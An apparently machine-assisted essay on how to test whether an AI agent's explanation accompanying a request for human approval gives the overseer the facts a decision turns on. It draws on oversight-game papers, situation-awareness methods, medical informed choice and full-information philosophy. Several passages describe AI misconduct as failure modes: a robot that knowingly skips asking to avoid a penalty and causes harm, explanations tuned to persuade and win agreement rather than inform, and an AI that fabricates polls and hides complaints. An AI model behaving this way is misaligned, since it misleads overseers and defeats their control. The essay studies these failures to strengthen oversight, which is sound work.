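# Measuring whether an explanation gives an overseer the knowledge a decision needs

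## Deference queries and what an explanation has to achieve

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing code, moving money, sending messages and deleting files. Ethical guidelines and laws, including the European Union's AI Act, call for human oversight of such systems when the risks are high. One way to provide oversight is to have the agent stop and ask a person to decide when it is unsure whether an action is acceptable. This request is called a deference query, and the person who must approve, refuse or change the proposed action is the overseer. The overseer usually has far less information about the case than the agent does, so the agent sends an explanation with the request, and the decision depends heavily on what that explanation conveys.

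For example, a company might have an agent tidy its storage. The agent finds an archive that looks unused and plans to delete it, but cannot tell whether another program still needs the files. So it holds off and sends the overseer the proposed deletion with its reasons: how old the files are, when anyone last opened them, and how much space the deletion would free. The overseer reads this, may check something, and approves or refuses, and the agent acts accordingly. Something may or may not break months later.

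This differs from the clarifying question an assistant asks after a vague request. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much the user's answer would improve its next action and asks only if that improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. On a household-planning benchmark with simulated users, it reached preference satisfaction of 56 to 59%, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In that setting the user already has the answer, because the question is about what the user wants. The overseer of the archive knows what the company wants but lacks the facts about the archive, and the agent has most of the facts that are known.

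### Why some designs rely on asking

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the most developed theoretical case for asking. It describes an agent meant to avoid disasters its designers never thought to list. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, say 95%, and judges each course of action by the model in that group under which it turns out worst. It then prefers the course with the best worst case.

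An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Roughly, the agent defers to the mentor when its worst plausible model predicts harm. More exactly, at each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent defers. It also defers whenever its best worst-case value is zero, which means that for every option, some plausible model predicts the lowest possible reward.

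Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero over time. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, it will never be the first to cause such an event. This is because one of the agent's models is of a world that behaves normally until the event occurs, after which all reward stops. Nothing the agent observes before the event can count against that model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps allowing for it and avoids causing the event. The theorem covers only events simple enough for the agent's models to detect, and the agent is an idealization that could be run only with very simple sets of models.

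Under the guarantee, disaster can come only through the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses the action outright, so there is no catastrophe if the mentor would not cause one unaided. An overseer who rules on the AI's own proposal is in a weaker position. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to critical failure, even if that mentor could be trusted never to take those actions unprompted. A system administrator might never think of deleting a particular archive, yet approve the deletion when an agent proposes it with plausible reasons. Having the overseer approve actions instead of choosing them therefore creates a need for explanation that the original theorem does not have.

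Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that asking for help requires a capable mentor, who may be costly or impractical to provide at scale, and studies an agent that instead abstains from action in unfamiliar situations. Abstaining works where doing nothing is an acceptable outcome. But *Safety cases for Pessimism* notes that a very cautious agent cannot act at all if there is a plausible way for every available action to end badly. A mentor's example gives the agent evidence that some courses of action are fine.

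A newer group of papers treats asking as a game between the AI and the human. In Overman and Bayati (2025), *The Oversight Game*, the AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the action only if the AI asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove conditions under which an AI that gains by acting more freely never makes the human worse off. They then train both players on a shared reward that penalises asking and overseeing as well as unsafe actions.

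Overman and Bayati ran two tests. In a grid world with lava that the agent had never met in training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, even though the overseer could only substitute a random action that avoided the lava. In 144 office-style scenarios, where an assistant might for instance place a trade without knowing the amount, the trained AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. These are good results on when to ask, but they don't show whether a person would answer well. In the grid world, Overman and Bayati assume that the human can identify danger. In the office scenarios, a language model plays the human, and the scenarios are built so that asking combined with overseeing leads to a safe step.

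*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops the assumption that the human can see the danger. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the floor operator cannot read them. A safe grasp is worth +430 to the operator and a grasp from a collapsing shelf −840, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. On average the grasp looks worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot knows the bracket is failing, but it expects no correction, so it avoids the penalty by not asking and topples the stack.

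Tong's remedy makes the request itself informative. If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, then a request proves there is one, and the operator stops the grasp. The model includes no explanation and needs none, because the robot knows for certain which of two states holds and one bit is enough to convey that. In a deference query, by contrast, the agent asks because it is unsure, so the overseer learns from the request only that the case is doubtful, not which way to decide. The agent must put anything else it has found in the explanation.

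### Why the answers are hard to evaluate

Deference queries are hard to evaluate in the ordinary way partly because they concern an action and its effects in the world, while much work on explaining AI concerns why a system produced an output. A faithful account of the agent's reasoning answers a deference query only so far as the reasoning contains the right facts. The answer also depends partly on values. In Tong's model, the robot knows how likely each outcome is and the operator knows how much each outcome matters, but neither knows both. An evaluator therefore cannot get the right answer from the AI's beliefs alone or the human's preferences alone.

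The overseer also cannot close the information gap by asking for the system's data. The operator could not interpret the robot's sensor stream even if she had it. In a second case, from Tong, a coding agent has read a whole codebase and found that a proposed change would expose a timing fault, but the chief executive who must approve the change cannot read code. Overman and Bayati list several ways people can lose control of a system that has no hostile intent, and one is that its decisions are too complex or too numerous for humans to oversee reliably. Every explanation is therefore a selection made by the system whose proposal is under review, and the overseer cannot see what was left out.

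Outcomes are a poor guide to whether an overseer decides well, though in most fields they eventually expose a bad decision procedure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help (2025)* models an agent that follows known behaviour in familiar states, asks a mentor in others, and never observes a reward. The justification is that in the real world one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. Anyone grading an overseer has the same problem, because a reckless approval that turns out well leaves the same record as a sound one. Even a harmful approval can look fine for a while. In Tong's warehouse example, one hazardous grasp in ten ends in a normal pick, with instability appearing only later. Refusals are even harder to grade, because an action that never happened has no outcome to inspect. Tong shows that an operator can learn from experience that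 a robot's proposals are dangerous, but the operator learns this by watching the dangerous proposals run.

### The archive in numbers

To illustrate these points with numbers, suppose that in the archive case, 20% of the archives the agent asks about still have something that depends on them, such as a yearly audit, a recovery procedure or a customer's contract. Suppose also that approving a safe deletion is worth +10 to the company, approving a harmful one is worth −100, and refusing is worth 0 because the archive stays where it is. The example leaves out the overseer's time and the option of changing the action, for instance by moving the archive to cheaper storage first.

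An overseer who knows only these figures should refuse. Approval is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 = 8 − 20 = −12 on average, and refusal is worth 0.

If the overseer's probability that the deletion is harmful is *p*, approval is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. So an explanation can change a sensible overseer's decision only by lowering *p* from 20% to below that threshold.

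This standard is more demanding than it may sound. Suppose that 80 of 100 queries are safe and 20 are harmful, and that the agent truthfully reports that no process has read the archive for thirty days. This is true of all 80 safe archives, but also of 10 harmful ones, since some jobs run quarterly or yearly. The chance of harm is then 10 in 90, or 1 in 9, which is still too high, so the overseer should refuse. Now suppose the agent has searched a full year of logs, and that all 80 safe archives but only 5 harmful ones would pass that search. The chance of harm falls to 5 in 85, or 1 in 17, and the overseer should approve. Both reports are true, relevant and reassuring, and a hurried reader might miss the difference, but only the second should change the decision.

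Tong's warehouse has a threshold of the same form. With no cost of overseeing, it is 430 / (430 + 840), or about 34%. The operator's 30% is just under that, so her default is to approve. The archive overseer's 20% is well above the 9% threshold, so the default there is to refuse. An explanation therefore helps in the warehouse by stopping harmful grasps, but helps with the archive by allowing safe deletions. An accurate warning that something depends on the files doesn't change the archive decision, because the overseer would have refused anyway. Anyone designing a test should work out the default decision first, because it determines which cases can show a benefit.

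### Satisfaction, trust, agreement and knowledge

An explanation can satisfy an overseer by being clear, courteous and seemingly complete. It can raise the overseer's trust, meaning their willingness to rely on the AI in this case and later ones. It can lead the overseer to agree with the AI and choose the action it favours. It can also give the overseer knowledge that improves the decision. Evaluators easily confuse these effects, partly because satisfaction, trust and agreement are much easier to record than knowledge.

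In the archive case, the agent that gets more agreement can produce worse decisions. An agent could recommend deletion in all 100 queries and write so persuasively that the overseer approves 90 of them, in the same proportion among safe and harmful archives. That is 72 safe deletions and 18 harmful ones, for a total of 720 − 1,800 = −1,080, so the overseer would have done better to refuse every request unread. A second agent could make the same recommendations but write drier explanations that help the overseer tell the archives apart. If the overseer then approves 50 safe deletions and 2 harmful ones, the total is 500 − 200 = +300. The persuasive agent still scores higher on agreement, by 90% to 52%, and may well score higher on satisfaction and trust.

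If the agent's recommendations are sound, an overseer who trusts them decides well without learning much about archives. That benefit comes from the agent's reliability, and a recommendation without reasons could have provided it too. An explanation that raises trust equally in every case does the most damage when the agent is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people rely on automated outputs and miss mistakes in them, and that they also override accurate outputs.

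A test of the explanation needs to measure whether the overseer's decision agrees with the one they would have made with full information, that is, knowing every fact that bears on the choice. This differs from agreement with the AI, which means that the overseer did what the AI favoured. The two kinds of agreement coincide only when the AI is right.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an oversight person is effective only with causal power over the system, self-control, fitting intentions and "epistemic access", which they define as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. A deference query gives the overseer causal power by design, since the agent waits for the answer. The explanation has to supply much of the epistemic access. According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer can be ignorant of a good deal as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. In the archive case, the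 overseer knows enough if they can tell whether the case falls above or below the threshold of 1 in 11. They do not need to understand the file format, the agent's search method or the history of the storage system, unless knowing one of those would move their estimate across that threshold. On average, such knowledge can be worth at most the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the gain from learning the true state before deciding.

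## Finding the facts a decision turns on and testing whether the overseer has them

To check whether an explanation has shown the archive overseer which side of the 1 in 11 threshold a case falls on, an evaluator can ask about the facts that put it there. A fact is decision-relevant if learning it would change the overseer's decision. The evaluator has to find these facts before writing questions, because an overseer can remember most of an explanation and still lack the one fact that would change their decision.

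### From payoffs to questions

The evaluator first lists the overseer's possible actions, the states of the world that affect how those actions turn out, and the value of each action in each state. The archive case so far has two actions (approve or refuse the deletion) and two states (something depends on the files or nothing does).

The list of actions needs care because adding one can change which facts matter. Suppose the overseer could also take the archive offline for a year, which is worth +6 if nothing needs the files and −10 if something does. At a 20% chance of harm, this option is worth 0.80 × 6 − 0.20 × 10 = +2.8, so it replaces refusal as the default. Deletion is now the better choice only if the chance of harm is below about 4%. The clean search of a year's logs leaves a 1 in 17 chance of harm, about 6%, so it would no longer justify deletion.

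With only the two original actions available, a reassuring fact changes the decision if it is less than 40% as common among harmful archives as among safe ones. The odds of harm start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and approval is the better choice only if they fall below 1 to 10. A clean year-long log, at 25%, would change the decision, but a clean thirty-day log, at 50%, would not.

Checking facts one at a time will miss those that change the decision only in combination. Suppose the archive's registered owner says she no longer needs it, and that owners say this of all 80 safe archives and 14 of the 20 harmful ones. Her statement alone isn't enough to justify approval. But if her statement and the thirty-day log are independent within each group, all 80 safe archives and only 7 harmful ones pass both checks. The chance of harm is then 7 in 87, about 8%, and the overseer should approve. A fact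 can also change the decision by changing a payoff. If a second copy of the files exists and reduces the loss from a harmful deletion from 100 to 20, approval is worth 8 − 4 = +4 even at a 20% chance of harm.

Now suppose the agent reports that it searched a full year of logs, covering both customers' access and the company's own systems, and found nothing. It adds that no second copy exists and that the files are compressed. The overseer should approve. After the overseer decides, the evaluator takes away the explanation and asks four questions.

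| Question | Correct answer | What a different answer would do | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far back did the log search go? | One year | At thirty days the chance of harm is 1 in 9, so the overseer should refuse | Yes |
| Would the search have shown a customer fetching the files from outside? | Yes | If not, and 12 harmful archives could pass instead of 5, the chance of harm is 12 in 92, so the overseer should refuse | Yes |
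| Does a second copy exist? | No | Approval is right either way | Not in this case |
| Are the files compressed? | Yes | Nothing, because compression is equally common among safe and harmful archives | No |

The question about the second copy would count if the search had covered only thirty days, because approval would then be worth about +6.7 with a copy and −2.2 without one. So the evaluator has to decide for each case which questions count. A plain average over all four questions would give 50% to an overseer who remembered the compression and the missing copy but neither of the facts that justify approval.

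Each question also needs an option for "the explanation did not say", so that the evaluator can spot facts the overseer has imagined. The evaluator should also ask the same questions of people who saw only the AI's recommended action, without its reasons. Some of them will answer correctly by guessing or from what they already knew, so the evaluator should credit the explanation only with the amount by which overseers who read it outscore this group.

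### Freezing the task and asking

Human-factors researchers have used questions like these since the 1980s to measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is present in a situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) includes several early trials of the method and Endsley's advice on running it.

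Endsley encourages operators to guess when unsure, because experienced people also rely on default expectations in real decisions. An answer counts as correct if it is close enough to the truth, for example within 10 miles per hour of the aircraft's actual groundspeed. The simulator's computer supplies most of the correct answers, and an expert observer with access to all the information supplies the rest. She also recommends drawing questions at random from everything the operator needs to know, since people shift their attention towards whatever they expect the test to cover. The same could happen with archives. After two or three cases with identical questions, an overseer would learn to look for the length of the log search, and later scores would partly reflect what the overseer had learned from the earlier questions.

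*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which used SAGAT to compare ways of explaining an AI teammate, describes the test as highly intrusive because it interrupts the task. Endsley tested whether these interruptions affect performance by having six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions with and without freezes. Neither the freezes nor the expectation of one significantly changed how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down or how often they were shot down themselves, though six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect. A deference query largely avoids the problem because the agent has already stopped to wait. The evaluator should still ask the questions after the decision, since asking about the log search beforehand would prompt the overseer to think about it. The questions should follow soon after, while the overseer still remembers the explanation.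 Endsley found no memory decay during freezes of up to five or six minutes.

Collier and Follesø adapted the method for nuclear control rooms, in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume. They wrote 105 questions, covering the past, present and future of 35 plant measurements, and asked twelve at each freeze. They scored false alarms as well as misses, so an operator could not do well by reporting a change in everything. Unexpectedly, awareness scores among the three better-qualified subjects fell from 0.81 to 0.62 when a text list of alarms that had stopped updating started updating again. Collier and Follesø suggest that the live list and a graphical overview together may have been too much to take in. The finding comes from only three people, and stopping the live list made no difference to their scores. Still, it is a reason to test what overseers retain instead of counting what an explanation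 contains.

Sanneman and Shah, in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply the same idea to explanations of AI. They sort explanations into those that convey what a system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in different circumstances. To decide what to ask a person, an evaluator breaks that person's goals into decisions and lists the information each decision requires. For example, an engineer supervising a planetary rover might have to state the battery level, the power needed to reach the next site, and whether the battery can cover both the drive and scientific work there. The last of these is the most directly relevant to whether to send the rover.

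This approach needs two changes for deference queries. The evaluator still has to put each item on the list through the payoff calculation, because information can support a decision without being able to change it. The evaluator also has to add questions about the world, such as whether the auditors will ask for the archive in April, because Sanneman and Shah concentrate on awareness of the AI's behaviour.

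*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An association of that size still leaves many people who know the facts but perform badly, or who perform well without knowing them. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon compared three methods and found that only freezing the task and testing recall correlated significantly with performance on a planning task. The three methods did not correlate significantly with one another either, so an overseer's own rating of how well they understood the case is a poor substitute for questions about it. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticise a 2019 synthesis by Endsley for using statistical significance to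 select and score results, which inflates the apparent link with performance.

### What medicine adds

The archive's payoffs belong to the company, and the overseer's job is to apply them. In medicine the payoffs belong largely to the patient, so two patients with the same knowledge can reasonably choose differently. Marteau, Dormandy and Michie's *A measure of informed choice* (2001) therefore defines an informed choice as one that rests on relevant knowledge, fits the person's values and leads to matching behaviour. Its measure combines eight questions about knowledge with four about attitude, and compares both with what the person did. For instance, a well-informed person who declines a screening test has made an informed choice if they disliked the test, but not if they favoured it.

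Researchers who study treatment decisions use the related term decision quality, which combines knowledge with a match between the treatment and what the patient wants. In *Measuring decision quality*, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) evaluated an instrument that measures it for breast cancer surgery. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* used such an instrument in a trial with hip and knee patients. Patients answered five questions, such as how many of 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement, and those who got at least four right (a score above 60%) counted as well informed. Patients counted as having made a good decision only if they were well informed and received the kind of treatment they preferred.

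Cut-offs like this are hard to defend. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening* defined good knowledge as more than five correct answers out of ten, and acknowledged that this was a pragmatic choice because no absolute standard exists. Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016), in *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, question both such thresholds and the practice of reducing informed choice to a yes or no.

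If the payoffs in a deference query are known, the evaluator can put the overseer's answers into the payoff calculation and see which decision they imply, which is better than setting an arbitrary pass mark. If an overseer believes the log search covered thirty days, their answers imply refusal, however many other questions they get right.

The payoff calculation can remove facts that make no difference to the decision, but it cannot add a fact that nobody suggested. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice. They also describe disagreement about what people need to know. In one study of breast-screening leaflets, experts wanted scientific precision and detailed statistics, while the participants preferred simple explanations. An engineer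 and a lawyer could disagree in the same way about an archive, so the evaluator should collect candidate facts from both before running the calculation.

### Acting after the AI has gone

An overseer can answer questions about an explanation from memory without being able to use it. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), known as the KITE study, used a more demanding test. First, 118 people worked with a language model to develop strategies for solving problems. They then had to implement the solutions on their own, so the model could help only through what they had understood.

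Models with higher benchmark scores generally led to better results, but inconsistently and with significant outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that transferring knowledge to people is a distinct capability that developers need to work on directly. So an evaluator cannot assume that a more capable agent leaves its overseers better informed, and should repeat the test when the underlying model changes. Success in the second phase presumably also depends on a person's own skill, so anyone adapting this design needs a comparison group without the AI's help.

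In the archive case, the evaluator could remove the explanation, then change one fact at a time and ask whether the overseer would still approve. An overseer who understood the case should refuse if the search had covered only thirty days, but still approve if the files were not compressed. These questions take only a minute or two, and they test whether the overseer can use the facts as well as recall them.

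### When knowledge and decisions come apart

Some overseers will answer every question correctly and still decide badly. They may know that the search covered a year but refuse out of habit, or know that it covered thirty days but approve because the agent sounded confident. Comparing two groups can reveal this. Suppose one group reads an explanation that reports a year-long search, and another reads the same text with the length changed to thirty days. If 90% of each group report the length correctly but 70% of each group approve, nearly everyone knows the length, but it hasn't affected the approval rate. Both explanations would still do well on a test that measured only knowledge.

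Before concluding that an overseer ignored what they knew, the evaluator should check which payoffs the overseer had in mind. An overseer who thinks a harmful deletion would cost 200, when it would actually cost 100, should approve only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 21. If the chance is 1 in 17, they are right to refuse by their own figures. Explaining the company's costs would correct their mistake, but saying more about the logs would not.

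Other overseers will miss the listed facts and still decide well. An overseer might forget everything about the log search but recall that the archive belonged to a business the company has since sold, along with all its obligations. If that is true, approval is sound even though the overseer scores zero. Small, who tried SAGAT with anaesthetists in another chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, suspected that it could underrate skilled people, who may be unable to recall facts quickly when asked out of context. In the same volume, Prince, Salas and colleagues describe 41 two-person crews who flew an uneventful simulated flight. All of them landed safely, although their scores on the questions ranged from 81 to 192. The high scorers had planned in more detail for bad weather, so their extra knowledge might have mattered on a harder flight.

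To find facts missing from the list, the evaluator can ask the overseer an open question about what settled the decision, right after the overseer decides and before the prepared questions. The evaluator then checks whether the stated fact is true and whether it would flip the choice. A fact that passes both checks belongs on the list for later overseers. If the fact is false, the overseer may have been lucky. But people do not always know or report their real reasons, and some relevant facts will occur to neither the overseer nor the evaluator. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare the overseer's choice with a reference decision, the best estimate of what that overseer would decide with full information.

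## Defining what it means to decide with full information

Suppose the company's legal department has a paper contract that requires the company to keep an archive for seven years. The agent cannot see the contract. It has searched a full year of logs, found nothing that uses the files, and told the overseer so. After the search, the chance of harm is 1 in 17, which is below the threshold of 1 in 11, so the overseer approves deleting the archive. Whether this matches the reference decision depends on what the evaluator means by full information. An overseer who knew every true fact would have refused because of the contract, while one who knew everything the agent knew would have approved.

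An evaluator cannot score the case without choosing between these definitions. The evaluator also has to decide whose values the reference decision should reflect, and how much time and reasoning skill to assume the informed overseer has.

### Which facts count

Of every 100 archives the agent asks about, all 80 safe ones and 5 of the 20 harmful ones pass the year-long search. An overseer who knew every true fact would approve 80 deletions and refuse 20, for a total of +800. One who knew only what the agent knew would approve all 85 that passed, for a total of 800 − 500 = +300. The two reference decisions differ in only five cases, but no explanation from the agent could have closed the gap of 500, because the agent didn't know the facts that the overseer would have needed.

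A company that wants to know whether the whole arrangement protects it, including the agent's search, should define full information as every true fact. For a test of the explanation alone, it is fairer to count only what the agent knows, but this penalises an overseer who knows something the agent doesn't. An overseer who remembers the contract and refuses has decided well, but that decision wouldn't match a reference decision based only on the agent's knowledge. The best definition for testing an explanation is therefore usually everything the agent and the overseer know between them.

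| Facts that count | Reference decision on the contract archive | Possible causes of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Every true fact | Refuse | A poor search, a poor explanation or a poor decision |
| Everything the agent knows | Approve | A poor explanation, a poor decision or an overseer who knew better |
| Everything the agent and overseer know between them | Approve, unless the overseer remembers the contract | A poor explanation or a poor decision |
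| Everything a specified search would find | Refuse if the search includes the legal department, otherwise approve | The same as for every true fact, except that nobody takes the blame for facts the search could not reach |

Once the evaluator has chosen a row of the table, they can shorten the list by counting only decision-relevant facts, but this works only if they consider the facts together. Suppose a fault had stopped the logging system for eleven months of the year. An overseer who knew only about the fault would refuse, as they would have done anyway, so the fault appears irrelevant. Knowing only about the clean search would change the decision to approval. Someone who checked the facts separately would therefore keep the search, drop the fault and conclude that an informed overseer approves. But the fault means that the search covers only about thirty days of activity, so with both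 facts the chance of harm is back to about 1 in 9 and the overseer should refuse.

### Whose values, and how much reasoning

The evaluator would normally hold the overseer's values fixed and change only their knowledge, but the two aren't always easy to tell apart. The overseer in the earlier example refuses at a 1 in 17 chance of harm because they put the loss from a harmful deletion at 200 instead of 100. If they misread the company's accounts, the 200 is a factual error, and the evaluator should correct it, which makes approval the reference decision. If they know the company's figure but think it gives customers too little weight, the 200 reflects their values, and correcting it would replace their judgement with the company's. In the archive case, the company has delegated the decision and stated the payoffs, so its figures apply. If an agent managed the overseer's own savings, the overseer's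 figures should apply.

The overseer's reasoning skill can also reverse the reference decision. In the earlier example, the owner's statement and a clean thirty-day log justify approval only when considered together, so an overseer who knows both facts but weighs them separately will refuse.

If the reference decision assumes correct reasoning, the refusal counts as a mismatch, which the agent could have prevented by giving the combined figure. The refusal counts as a match if the reference decision assumes only the overseer's usual reasoning, and the test then cannot detect the missing step. Time raises the same problem, since an overseer might combine the facts correctly in an hour but not in two minutes. For a test of explanations, it makes sense to assume correct reasoning, because explanations are partly meant to help the overseer reason.

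### The informed self in philosophy

Philosophers have faced similar choices in defining what is good for a person. Full-information accounts define it as what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts, rather than simply what the person does want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates the problem with relying on actual desires through the example of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces versions of the full-information account from John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

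Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to relevant information. He limited that information to what the science of the person's day and publicly accessible evidence could supply. Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), objected that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on the state of science. The objection has much less force against a reference decision, since an overseer must decide at a particular time, with whatever anyone knows by then.

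Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) distinguishes a person's informed self from their actual self. On this account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they considered that self's situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The account therefore doesn't assume that the actual person shares the informed self's tastes. In Shemmer's example, someone who has learned mathematics may enjoy difficult proofs, but that is little evidence of what would be good for a labourer who has never studied it. An evaluator can likewise ask what a fully informed adviser would recommend for the overseer's actual task.

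David Enoch asked in 2005 why informed desires should have more authority than actual ones. He argued that charging a watch's battery makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If desires themselves make things good, there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to track. Sobel replied that information shows a person what an option would really be like, much as cleansing the palate between flavours helps someone choose a favourite ice cream. Enoch's challenge is easier to meet in the archive case. The overseer's beliefs don't affect whether a customer depends on the files, so information improves the decision as a charged battery improves the watch.

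### Can anyone absorb and compare everything?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern outlines his argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To compare two possible lives, a person must know what each is like from the inside, which a description may be unable to convey. If the person lives one life after the other, memories of the first change the experience of the second. If they forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, they may judge the lives differently at different moments, with no way to tell which judgement counts.

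Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion by considering the adviser's character. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so readily that it would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

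Several replies relax the requirement of complete information or perfect comparison. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape the criticism, and Norlin proposes requiring only everything the person is capable of knowing. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. A commenter on Gwern's outline suggests that neither of two lives ranks above the other if informed versions of a person disagree about which they prefer.

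Most of the difficulty about experience disappears in the archive case, because the overseer compares approval with refusal and the company has already assigned payoffs to the outcomes. The overseer can know that an audit needs the files without having worked as an auditor. But choosing the payoffs may itself require experience. If the archive held recordings of dying patients talking to their families, the person setting the payoff for losing them might not know how bad that would be without having suffered such a loss. A stated payoff lets the test go ahead, but whoever chose it still faces that difficulty.

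The problem of absorbing all the information is harder to solve. Loeb worried that learning enough to judge one's own good might take lifetimes. Similarly, an agent that has read a whole codebase may have more information than its overseer could read in a working life. Most of those facts could not move the chance of harm across the threshold, so an informed overseer doesn't need them, but a person or a program still has to go through them to find the ones that could.

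### Does the informed self still speak for the actual one?

Rosati also argues that an informed adviser may not care about the same things as the person it advises. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but if she lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. She would be like someone who hates chocolate and hears that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie. Murphy quotes a related worry from Sobel, that full information removes limitations that help shape people's capacity to value things.

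Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be, which may conflict with their other desires. Rosati herself allows that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek it. The archive decision easily meets that condition, because the overseer reads the explanation to find out whether the deletion is safe, and the contract bears directly on that. Reading the contract also doesn't change the overseer's personality.

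Rosati's worry also applies if becoming informed takes long training. An overseer who spent two years learning engineering to follow the agent's evidence might come to care more about tidy systems and less about anxious customers. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the intuition that the ends used to judge a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and argues that the actual person would be unreasonable to follow that self. An evaluator can similarly ignore any change in the overseer's goals that the facts do not require. Stating the payoffs has this effect automatically, since the informed overseer has to use the same figures.

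Shemmer also argues that the informed self should give advice only if someone the actual person reasonably trusts could see why it is justified. This is a sensible condition for deference queries. The chief executive in Tong's example cannot read code but could accept a reference decision that a trusted engineer had checked.

Shemmer goes further and concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for the actual self depends on what information it could reliably convey. An evaluator should not build this limit into the reference decision, because any fact too difficult to explain would then not count as part of full information, and an explanation that omitted it could still get a perfect score. It is better to include such facts and record separately how many mismatches they cause.

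### Formulations in AI research

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a principle called informed oversight. It concerns misalignment, which the paper defines as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. An overseer could rule this out by knowing everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and always endorsing those outputs correctly. For a single output, the goal is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited ability to reflect. In terms of the choices above, the facts are those the AI knows, and there is no limit on reasoning about them.

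Shah and colleagues define what an AI knows to include any factor in its behaviour that researchers could in principle detect inside the system, even if the AI cannot put that factor into words. If training had given the archive agent a habit of proposing deletion whenever a file name contains "test", that habit would count as something it knows. An evaluator will usually have to rely on a record of what the agent read, ran and wrote, and should disclose this, because the record may miss such habits.

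Full information does not include facts that the AI itself doesn't know. If an AI jokes about death because nobody told it that the user is at a funeral, Shah and colleagues classify the harm as a mistake. Mistakes call for other remedies, such as a separate system that checks actions before they take effect. The case of the unseen contract is also a mistake. An overseer who knew only what the agent knew would approve that deletion, so real losses can occur even with a perfect score on this standard.

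The same paper describes an AI that plans a city with identical neighbourhoods, fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints. The AI believes that people would agree with it "if they knew better". This is a good reason not to let the agent under test supply the reference decision, since an agent can use a claim about what informed people would want as an excuse to override them.

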